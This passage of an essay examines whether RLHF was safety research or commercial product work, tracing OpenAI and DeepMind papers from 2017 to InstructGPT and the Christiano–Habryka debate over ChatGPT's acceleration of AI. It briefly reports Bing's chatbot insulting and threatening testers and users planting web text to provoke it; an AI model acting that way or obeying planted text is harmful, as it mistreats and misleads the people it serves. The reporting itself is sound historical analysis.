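In the same 2023 account, Christiano wrote that improving or studying RLHF was not automatically alignment research, or even necessarily good for the world. He said researchers needed an argument that their work would help with an important failure. His examples included getting more correct answers from AI in areas where people can't easily judge them, and fixing cases in which a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

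The 2017 paper passes this test fairly easily if one accepts his argument, because the later proposals needed a practical way to learn from human judgments. The 2019 experiments extended this method to language, and the 2020 over-optimization experiment measured a failure that all three proposals would have to avoid. Improving the summaries is harder to justify this way. Christiano recalled that his team had polished the 2020 result until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then started applying it to products.

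The argument he found most convincing against his early work was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models, since most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar techniques to show interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he estimated that he was wrong by a factor of about 100.

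## The organizational explanation: laboratories, safety teams and their vocabulary

A simpler explanation for the label, independent of Christiano's plan, is that the researchers worked on safety teams, and people on safety teams usually call their work safety research. A robotics group that ran the same experiments would probably have called them robotics research.

### OpenAI before it had a product

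When the Atari results came out in June 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit about 18 months old, with roughly 55 employees and nothing to sell. Amodei told Wiblin the next month that its main donors were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. When Wiblin asked what would happen if OpenAI built a very profitable AI, Amodei said that he had no interest in getting rich from it and that money might not mean much by then.

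One donation bears directly on the label. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to encourage "alignment research" if there was promising work to do.

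Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would make safety research more legitimate and improve career prospects for the people doing it. It planned an informal review every year and, after three years, would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. Three months after the grant, OpenAI's safety team announced a result as a step toward safe AI. Such a funder would want to see this, but the grant did not depend on calling any particular project safety, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone chose the wording to please a donor.

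Amodei and Christiano also influenced their funder, Open Philanthropy, as its technical advisers. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories that best fitted its aims. The funder and the safety team shared a vocabulary because they belonged to the same small circle, and it is hard to tell which group used it first.

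Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, and only two of OpenAI's 55 or so employees were on the safety team. Soon after the grant, the blogger Hoffman objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was drawing attention and money away from groups such as MIRI by presenting short-run work on AI capabilities as a way to reach safe superintelligence. People were therefore questioning OpenAI's use of the word "safe" well before RLHF made any money.

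### DeepMind's safety team

Less is public about how DeepMind's team began. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but that it was unclear when the group had formed. DeepMind was doing safety research by June 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists a paper from that month by Laurent Orseau and a co-author on systems that do not learn to resist human interruption. Christiano and colleagues thanked Krakovna, Ortega and Orseau for reading drafts of the 2017 paper, so DeepMind's safety researchers contributed to the project as readers as well as authors.

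DeepMind's undated page *We want AI to benefit the world* divides the safety teams' work into specification, robustness and assurance. Learning a reward from people had an obvious place in DeepMind's safety program under specification, which is about giving a system the right objective.

DeepMind also did practical work. Its algorithms had helped Google cut its electricity bill, and its health division had an agreement for patient data from three London hospitals. Some of DeepMind's projects in 2017 could therefore be called "product work", but the term would not have suited this one, because teaching a simulated robot to do backflips was of no practical use to Google.

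The safety label was also useful in relations between the laboratories. Amodei told Wiblin that his team spent some of its time on how to get AI organizations to cooperate. When OpenAI's researchers announced the 2017 results, they wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind planned to keep working together on long-term safety. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that Leike wanted this too. The two laboratories were competing for the same researchers and breakthroughs, and safety was probably one of the easier subjects for them to work on together.

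### When "product work" became a possible description

The method's possible practical uses were public in 2017. Amodei said it might help with driving, organizing events, writing and tech support, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*. But it had so far worked only in very simple environments, and OpenAI had no customers.

By 2019 the position was less clear. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and salaries. It called the company "capped-profit". The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit, which kept control. (The for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.)

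OpenAI wrote that its day-to-day work would not change, and that it would focus on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe artificial general intelligence before working out how to earn a return. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing new technology. When the GPT-2 paper followed in September, OpenAI had investors and a commercial partner but no product. The researchers could have called their experiments groundwork for one, although their summarizer mostly copied sentences and was far from ready to sell.

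That changed on June 11, 2020, when OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and get a continuation back. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that it was OpenAI's first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) used the same phrase that September, when it announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, defended the launch to Vanian with a line from Walt Disney about making money in order to make more movies.

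In the launch announcement for its API, last updated on September 18, OpenAI (2020) told customers that they could improve the model's performance on a task by giving it examples or "by learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". So the company was offering learning from human feedback as a product feature at about the time its researchers were finishing the summarization paper, which came out in September. The paper's main text does not mention the API.

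Reddit was one of the first companies to test the API, but this is probably unrelated to the summarization models' training on Reddit posts. Other researchers had published the collection of posts in 2017, and the GPT-2 team had used it before there was an API.

OpenAI also gave safety reasons for selling access to GPT-3. It wrote that working with customers would show what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model, which would be impossible after an open release. From then on, people at OpenAI could describe the same work as both safety work and business without contradicting themselves.

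OpenAI's researchers were calling the method safety work three years before the company had a product, so the label cannot have begun as a way to disguise a commercial product. It could still have become commercially convenient later. In 2017 and 2019, the obvious alternative label was "machine learning research", which is how the papers mostly described the work.

### What the papers and announcements called the work

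The table shows how often each text uses "safe" and "align", including related words such as "safety" and "misalignment". The counts leave out reference lists, appendices and the titles of other works.

| Text | "Safe" and related words | "Align" and related words |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 announcement, OpenAI | 5 | 1 |
| 2017 announcement, Leike and colleagues | 3 | 0 |
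| 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 announcement, OpenAI | 5 | 0 |
| 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues | 3 | 9 |
| 2020 announcement, OpenAI | 1 | 4 |

In 2017 the safety label appeared almost entirely in the announcements. The paper's introduction refers once to "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and the paper ends with the hope that powerful systems will serve complex human values. Otherwise it reads as a paper about making RL work with less human effort. OpenAI's announcement uses "align" only once, in the everyday sense, when discussing whether feedback has to match a game's normal score. Press coverage gave a much stronger impression of safety research. *Wired* ran its story under the headline "Two Giants of AI Team Up to Head Off the Robot Apocalypse".

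The difference is even clearer in 2019, because the same eight people gave different motivations in their paper and their announcement. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in the paper that they were motivated by language tasks with too few examples to imitate, where automatic scores were poor substitutes for the real goal. In the announcement, they wrote that they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans".

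Both statements can be true, and the paper's conclusion combines them, describing the work as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Its first argument, about capability, is that imitation does not teach a model to correct the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own, and that RL on automatic scores can make writing worse. Dialogue is especially difficult, it argues, because nobody can define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. On the safety side, the paper mentions amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. The announcement adds that a learned reward can include rules such as "don't lie".

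This pattern fits two explanations. The researchers may have done ordinary machine learning and then added safety for the public, or they may have cared mostly about safety and left it out of papers that skeptical reviewers would read. Amodei had said openly that he wanted safety research to be worth doing as machine learning, so we would expect him to make a paper's case on those terms either way.

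In 2020 the pattern reversed. Stiennon and colleagues put the long-term worry in their introduction, writing that concerns about AI systems not doing what people want had motivated the methods "in part". Near the end they went further, calling the benefits of aligning machine learning with its designers' preferences their primary motivation. Part of this change came about because the conference that accepted the paper had just started to require a statement of broader impact. That statement contains three of the paper's nine uses of "align" and related words.

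The announcement gave short-term and long-term aims more equal weight. OpenAI presented the project as part of its safety work, then wrote that in the short term it wanted to find out whether human feedback could make its models better at useful tasks.

The 2020 paper also used "misalignment" in two senses. It first used the word for the gap between imitating human writing and producing good summaries. The GPT-2 team had called a similar gap a "mismatch" the year before. A page later, "misalignment" means the danger that future AI systems will not do what people want. Stiennon and colleagues did explain how they thought the two were related. They wrote that a summary with a made-up fact does little harm and is easy to spot, but that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Someone could disagree with that argument, but using one word for both problems makes it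 easier to overlook.

Safety researchers had used "alignment" in this sense among themselves for years before it appeared in a paper about summarizing Reddit posts. Taylor et al. called their 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. By July 2017, Christiano's blog, which he had once described as being about AI control, was called AI Alignment. When OpenAI became a capped-profit company in March 2019, it defined its safety work as making sure AI systems are "aligned with human values".

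Leike gave a reason why some of them might have welcomed the change. When Wiblin asked him what experts called the problem, he mentioned "AI alignment" among other terms. He said they were "unfortunately stuck with" the term "AI safety", which he thought falsely implied that other AI research was unsafe. This is some of the best evidence for the organizational explanation, since Leike worked on a team with "safety" in its name and used the word because everyone else did, even though he disliked it.

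### From safety team to Alignment team

The names of OpenAI's teams also changed. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) gives Amodei's title as team lead for safety research. In 2019, the company had about 100 people and three areas: capabilities, safety and policy. A footnote in the 2020 paper credits the "OpenAI Reflection team", led by Christiano. Two years later, a footnote in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), credits the "OpenAI Alignment team", led by Ryan Lowe and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind.

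Many of the same people worked on successive projects. Four of the nine people who wrote the summarization paper also worked on InstructGPT. So did Alex Ray, who had co-written OpenAI's 2017 announcement, and John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. When Christiano appeared on AXRP in December 2021, the host introduced him as having run OpenAI's "language model alignment team", which was probably a plainer name for the Reflection team.

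The 2020 paper uses "alignment" often, although the team behind it was then called "Reflection", a name that would have meant nothing to most readers. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the organizational explanation, in which researchers named their work after their team. Judging by the papers' footnotes, "alignment" was used to describe the research before it became the team's name.

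People at OpenAI changed their minds about what a model should be aligned with, from human values in 2019 to mostly the preferences of the system's designer in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues later wrote about aligning models with the people who use them, and counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless. They acknowledged that their training aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with any broader notion of human values.

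A company can measure whether a model follows instructions much more easily than whether it shares human values, and it can sell a model that follows instructions. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers of the API, and Peter Welinder, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written the announcement that launched the API. When OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credited techniques from "our alignment research". The safety team of 2017 had worked at a nonprofit without customers, while its successor was improving the company's main product. OpenAI used "alignment" for both the research and the product improvement.

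### The same method under other names

If the setting produced the label, similar work elsewhere should have had different labels. It largely did.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system, introduced in 2009, also learned a reward function from a person's feedback, though on much simpler tasks. They described it as a way of "interactively shaping agents". Riad Akrour and others, whose basic approach the 2017 algorithm followed, presented their papers as work on preference-based learning and "programming by feedback". In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for comparisons between short stretches of behavior, much as Christiano and colleagues later did, but tested the idea with simulated people. Patrick Pilarski and others used human feedback in 2011 to train the controller of a prosthetic limb.

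Language researchers also had practical goals. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and others published a paper titled *Can Neural Machine Translation Be Improved with User Feedback?* The GPT-2 team took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and others, who worked on learning people's implicit preferences in dialogue.

The closest comparison is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), in which Florian Böhm and others described a summarizer that learned from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. OpenAI's GPT-2 team was doing nearly the same thing at nearly the same time, with articles from the same collection. Böhm's group emphasized better summaries in its title, while OpenAI announced its project as a way to advance safety techniques.

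But titles are weak evidence of what people cared about, since those of the three founding papers don't mention safety or alignment either. A reader with only a list of titles could not pick out the papers from safety teams, and might well guess that *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* came from the same group. OpenAI and DeepMind differed from other groups mostly in their announcements and in the other papers their researchers were writing, such as those on debate and recursive reward modeling.

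The comparison shows that nothing in the method made it safety research. People could use it to improve a translation system or a prosthetic arm without thinking about superintelligence. The label had to come from the researchers or from the places where they worked. The two influences are hard to separate, because people who worried about AI risk went to work on safety teams.

### Whether the team or the motive came first

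Christiano and Amodei, the two central figures at OpenAI, were already motivated by safety when they joined. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, and both men had helped to write *Concrete Problems* before they arrived. Amodei joined around July 2016, partly because he thought OpenAI was a good place to think about safety alongside people doing AI research. A year later, the safety team still consisted of the two of them, so they can't have got their vocabulary from it.

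The organizational explanation works better for people who came later. When Ziegler arrived in 2018, OpenAI already had a safety team with a project under way and a settled way of describing it. DeepMind had the same when Leike joined. The explanation works better still for people who joined OpenAI after 2020, when a new employee could work on a commercial model while belonging to a team called Alignment.

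Recruitment helped sustain the vocabulary. OpenAI's researchers ended the 2017 announcement by inviting readers who wanted to work on such problems to join the safety team. Wiblin's interviews with Amodei and Leike were partly career guides for listeners who wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and Leike told them that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning. Whether or not the safety label was accurate, it helped laboratories attract people who cared about safety, and those recruits went on using it.

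The interviews are also the best evidence of what the researchers said about their motives before the method had commercial value. Leike told Wiblin that in the short term the method was just useful for solving problems that had been difficult before. In the longer term, he said, he and his colleagues were thinking about what objective to give an artificial general intelligence, and this was a small step toward learning what people value. That matches Christiano's later account fairly well, but Leike was speaking as a member of a safety team to an organization that encouraged people to join such teams, so his account is not independent confirmation. Still, he had no product to defend, and he volunteered the ordinary uses first.

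In 2017, the blogger jefftk asked Amodei why anyone would need to work on safety for altruistic reasons, given that companies want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that safety research was difficult and more useful in the long run than in the short run, so companies would tend to do too little of it. He added that there were many more promising directions than researchers, so what people worked on depended heavily on their interests. On this view, a safety team does useful work earlier than the market would have funded it. Learning from human feedback fits that description, since OpenAI's team began three years before the company had anything to sell.

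Where people worked can explain why a word came easily to them, but it can't show that they were wrong to use it. A biologist at a cancer institute will call almost any project cancer research, and many of those projects are about cancer. Finding out which ones are requires looking at the experiments and the reasons for doing them. Amodei and Christiano had their reasons before they joined OpenAI. They co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano was at Berkeley. If they had stayed there, they might never have trained a robot to do a backflip, but they would probably still have called such work safety research.

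## The critics' view: a commercial technique developed under a safety name

In January 2021, four months after the summarization paper, OpenAI gave some of its customers a model trained to follow instructions. According to Christiano, the members of his team who had begun applying the method to products eventually formed a separate team under Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the paper. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time, and Leike took over his old team. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that spring, Christiano said he had left largely because he wanted to work on more theoretical problems in alignment.

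A year later, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for GPT-3 users on its API. It announced that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and cited the 2017 and 2020 papers as examples of that research. In November 2022, it introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT.

Critics accept the connection but object to its consequences. Their charge is easier to assess in parts, because someone could consistently believe that the researchers sincerely wanted to make AI safer, that their method sped up a dangerous technology anyway, and that "alignment" was still a fair word for the method.

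### What the method was worth to OpenAI

The InstructGPT paper contains some of the critics' best evidence. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

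The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with a few examples of instructions being followed, but they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 more, and RL took 60. For less than 2% of the original computation, OpenAI got a bigger improvement in helpfulness than a model a hundred times larger would have given. Ouyang and colleagues listed this among their lessons for alignment research, and wrote that investing in the alignment of existing models was currently more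 cost-effective than training larger ones, which would have been as interesting to investors as to safety researchers.

The gains in safety were less impressive. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced only about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and no fewer when the prompt didn't. On two tests of social bias it was no better. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought that following such instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

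### Which models OpenAI trained with RL

For most of the time OpenAI was selling models that followed instructions, it seems not to have trained them with RL. Both critics and defenders often miss this complication.

The version that customers got in January 2021 had been trained on written demonstrations. In the January 2022 announcement, OpenAI called RLHF its core technique, but said in a footnote that its deployed models used the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". Later that year, in an index of its models, OpenAI identified this method as FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. It listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as examples. Text-davinci-003 was the first main model in the series trained with a reward model and PPO, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s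 Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains. It came out about a week before ChatGPT.

Many people had assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an essay that had blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in the model's answers. In a 2025 discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of misleading readers for ten months of 2022. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that the mistake was easy to make and the company had done little to correct it. The second view fits the evidence better, since the announcement included the footnote from the start. But "slightly different" understates the omission of the step that the announcement treated as central.

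FeedME uses human judgments, so some people count it as a form of RLHF. But it has no reward model and doesn't train the language model to maximize a score. The technique from the three founding papers therefore didn't reach most of OpenAI's customers until the end of 2022.

### Habryka's argument

In 2023, Christiano defended his early work on an online forum run by Oliver Habryka, who made the most detailed case against it in the comments. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he thought ChatGPT had proved it.

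Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, known mainly to developers, and ChatGPT, known to the general public. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF. When a bank estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any previous consumer app, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

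He also argued that supervised training could not easily have done the same job. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially mainly because they said offensive or embarrassing things. It is hard to write demonstrations that cover everything a chatbot should avoid, but labelers can penalize a bad answer when they see one. Christiano himself had promoted RLHF as a flexible way to train for whatever people wanted, so it would be strange if that flexibility had no commercial value.

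Christiano disagreed, and thought ChatGPT succeeded less because of RLHF than because OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to ordinary users and put it on a free public website. People hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020, and they saw it all at once when ChatGPT came out. He believed that a model trained only on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that if ChatGPT hadn't surprised the public, GPT-4 probably would have. He thought it was reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he would not blame it on RLHF.

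### Did RL make the difference?

OpenAI sold instruction-following models for nearly two years before ChatGPT without causing a sensation. Only one of them, text-davinci-003, was trained with RL, and it was available for only about a week before ChatGPT, too short a time to tell how much attention it would have attracted without a chat window. The muted response seems at first to be the best evidence on Christiano's side, because it suggests that the free chat interface was what mattered, but it isn't enough to settle whether RLHF was essential to a popular chatbot. RLHF wasn't essential to selling access to GPT-3, since OpenAI could run a business on supervised models.

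Christiano also pointed to comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he read as showing a real but modest benefit from RL. This is only rough evidence. OpenAI said that even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so RL may not have been the only difference. Text-davinci-002, the supervised model, had already learned from outputs that people rated highly, so the comparison leaves out part of the value of human feedback.

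Another commenter thought such tests might measure the wrong thing. RL might improve a model's good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones, and a company decides whether to release a chatbot largely based on its bad answers. One user had informally tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and been unimpressed, then found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns dialogue, which ordinary benchmarks mostly ignored.

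The InstructGPT paper has a cleaner comparison because all its models started from GPT-3. Adding examples to the prompt helped, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and RL improved results significantly again. But Ouyang and colleagues had many more rankings than demonstrations, so part of the improvement from RL may have come from the extra data. The 2021 experiment on book passages was a fairer test, and a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons did better there too.

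Supervised training can, however, do a great deal by itself. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* notes that many specialized models use nothing else, and that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain. The evidence as a whole suggests that Christiano's claim that imitation works "nearly as well" is a bit too strong for a general assistant, but much closer to the truth than the idea that RLHF accounted for the whole difference.

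In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that soon insulted and threatened some of the people testing it. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment and concluded that the best alternative to RLHF produced a chatbot no company could sell.

Other commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that the Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although their developers hadn't used RLHF either, so Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly. The chatbot also read search results, and some users were planting text on the web to provoke it. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, though he doubted it and offered to bet. Bing's chatbot also ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. The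 case shows that a badly trained chatbot can embarrass a large company, but it is weak evidence about RL, because there were so many other differences and only a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

### Would someone else have built it?

Even if RLHF was important to ChatGPT, the safety researchers who developed it may not have changed much, because someone else might soon have developed it. Christiano was confident that someone would have. He said that if companies had done without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

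Christiano gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in RL, had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and liked making useful things. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on his own.

Habryka found this unpersuasive because he thought Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial products. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems* and worked at the same company as Christiano, so he is a poor example of an independent inventor. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF at laboratories with no connection to Christiano's circle. He knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had it apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

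DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and published in September 2022, fits Habryka's pattern better than it might appear to, because one of its senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had led the GPT-2 experiments before leaving OpenAI in 2019. Habryka also understated his case on timing. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else making the same advance, but the gap was nearly two and a half years.

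Academic groups had trained language systems on human judgments before OpenAI did or at about the same time, but they lacked large models and the money to run the method at scale. Both were becoming more common by 2022, and interest in RL grew for other reasons as well. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how large-scale RL for reasoning became the center of training in 2025. Companies with that much interest in RL would very likely have come to use human preferences as a source of reward anyway, perhaps a year or two later than they did.

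If others would have developed RLHF soon anyway, its developers deserve less credit for its benefits and less blame for its harms. One commenter told Christiano that his argument, if correct, made his work roughly neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. Later that year, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration", since he had expected it to happen at some point.

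That answer makes sense, but it requires him to hold that having RLHF a little earlier helped safety researchers a lot and companies only a little. This could be true, since safety researchers needed the method before they could test proposals such as debate, and companies in 2018 had no language model good enough to sell. The claim becomes harder to defend by 2022.

### How many weeks?

The two sides were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. Christiano first found Habryka's $10 billion totally unreasonable, partly because he thought that giving so much credit to every important event in AI would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in that objection. Independent causes don't add up in the ordinary way. If each of 100 causes can push investment up or down by $10 billion, some of them cancel out, and the typical combined change is

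$$\sqrt{100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

and not $1,000 billion.

Habryka and Christiano had also meant different things by investment. Habryka included what companies like Google spent on AI internally, and guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. His $10 billion was only 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he would probably agree with that.

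They then estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence would arrive as a result. Habryka's figure was higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly toward building such systems than most AI spending does. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. Christiano separately estimated the effect of his own early work in a footnote he added long afterward.

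| Who made the estimate | What it measures | How much sooner AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |

The first two figures cover everything about ChatGPT, including its website and price, and none of the figures is an estimate of RLHF's effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would imply at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano attributed much less to it, so his figure for RLHF would presumably be a small part of 1 to 4 weeks.

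The few days in the last row cover only Christiano's contribution, including work on training language models that had nothing to do with human feedback. He called the estimate a wild guess. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and three-tenths of a percent of that period is about four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks measures something different, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's.

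All of these numbers are informal guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them. They are mainly useful for showing where the two men disagreed: whether the world lost a month or a few months because of ChatGPT, and how to divide the blame.

Christiano had other reasons for thinking the harm was small. If researchers had held RLHF back, he argued, people would have gone on underestimating language models, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. On the podcast he guessed that a one-year slowdown would lose between half and two-thirds of its value for this reason. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and people would vote against them. One commenter objected that the public could also use the extra time to decide not to rush ahead at all.

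He said on the podcast that slower AI development was good on balance and that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful overall, though some of the harm was offset because it also led governments to start preparing. He still thought that alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to justify the acceleration it caused.

### Building bigger models in order to align them

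The critics' stronger argument concerns GPT-2 and GPT-3 more than RLHF. Christiano agreed that the big argument against safety researchers' work in those years was that they helped train language models.

The two projects were linked. In 2019, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that his team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. This is better evidence than the Anthropic founders' later recollection that RLHF was the whole reason for scaling, because Amodei said it at the time. According to Hao's book on OpenAI, he and other safety researchers trained the series of larger and larger models that led to GPT-2. He then pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should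 build the model as fast as possible but delay its release to allow time to make it safe.

According to Hao, the launch of the GPT-3 API led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook to ask their employers for similar resources. If OpenAI built GPT-3 partly because researchers wanted to run RLHF on a capable model, RLHF may have affected AI progress more by giving people a reason to build large models than by improving those models afterward.

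RLHF was probably an important reason for GPT-2 and one of several for GPT-3. But Google researchers had invented the transformer, and Radford's first GPT model had no connection with alignment. Hao also reports other motives for scaling at OpenAI, including disappointing progress in robotics and a desire to raise the company's profile. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, recalled that the safety team studied scaling partly because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously.

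Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training program called AI Safety Camp, draws on these events in an essay about Anthropic's founders. Ellen argues that the founders acted as moderate accelerationists and gave safety as the reason, and that RLHF made GPT "usable in superficially safe ways and, as a result, commercialisable".

But Ellen also writes that the first company to build such a model would probably have trained it for the same superficial kinds of safety, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. If so, RLHF added little to what market pressure would have produced, and its inventors bear little responsibility for commercialization. The argument about scaling still holds, because few companies in 2019 were willing to spend that much on a language model with no obvious use.

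### Was anyone pretending?

Habryka thought the researchers had misjudged how commercially important their work would be, an argument that doesn't depend on bad faith. He described conversations in which people sincerely told him it wouldn't matter much. He recalled, though he admitted his memory might be faulty, Christiano reasoning that if RLHF were a real obstacle to selling language models, more people who wanted to sell them would already be working on it. That argument was sensible in 2020 but looked much weaker after ChatGPT was released.

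After 2020, commercial and safety motives are harder to separate. Lowe's team meant to improve a product, and several of its members also wanted to make AI safer. Jacob Hilton, who worked on RL at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he felt "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that there was still room for research with no obvious application. He suspects that staying insulated is harder now. His account is evidence against the idea that commercial managers directed all of the safety research, though a researcher can feel free and still be hired because the work is likely to be useful.

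Christiano would have objected to the idea that work is suspect because it is useful. He thought a field that accepted this idea would avoid every problem whose solution might improve AI products, and perhaps avoid engineering altogether. Its researchers would then have no experience to draw on when they finally had to make a dangerous system safe.

### Was the label accurate?

InstructGPT was alignment work in the broad sense of the word, because it followed users' instructions much more often than GPT-3. Anyone who objects to calling that alignment is objecting to the broad definition, which had been public since at least 2018.

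The objection to the definition is serious, though. If alignment means getting AI to do what its users want, almost any product improvement can qualify. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of the field, argues that alignment researchers helped the leading companies advance "under the banner of safety". According to the essay, they contributed so much to AI capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

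In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and others compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A company can therefore improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model. They proposed reserving the term "AI safety" for goals whose progress can be measured separately from general capability.

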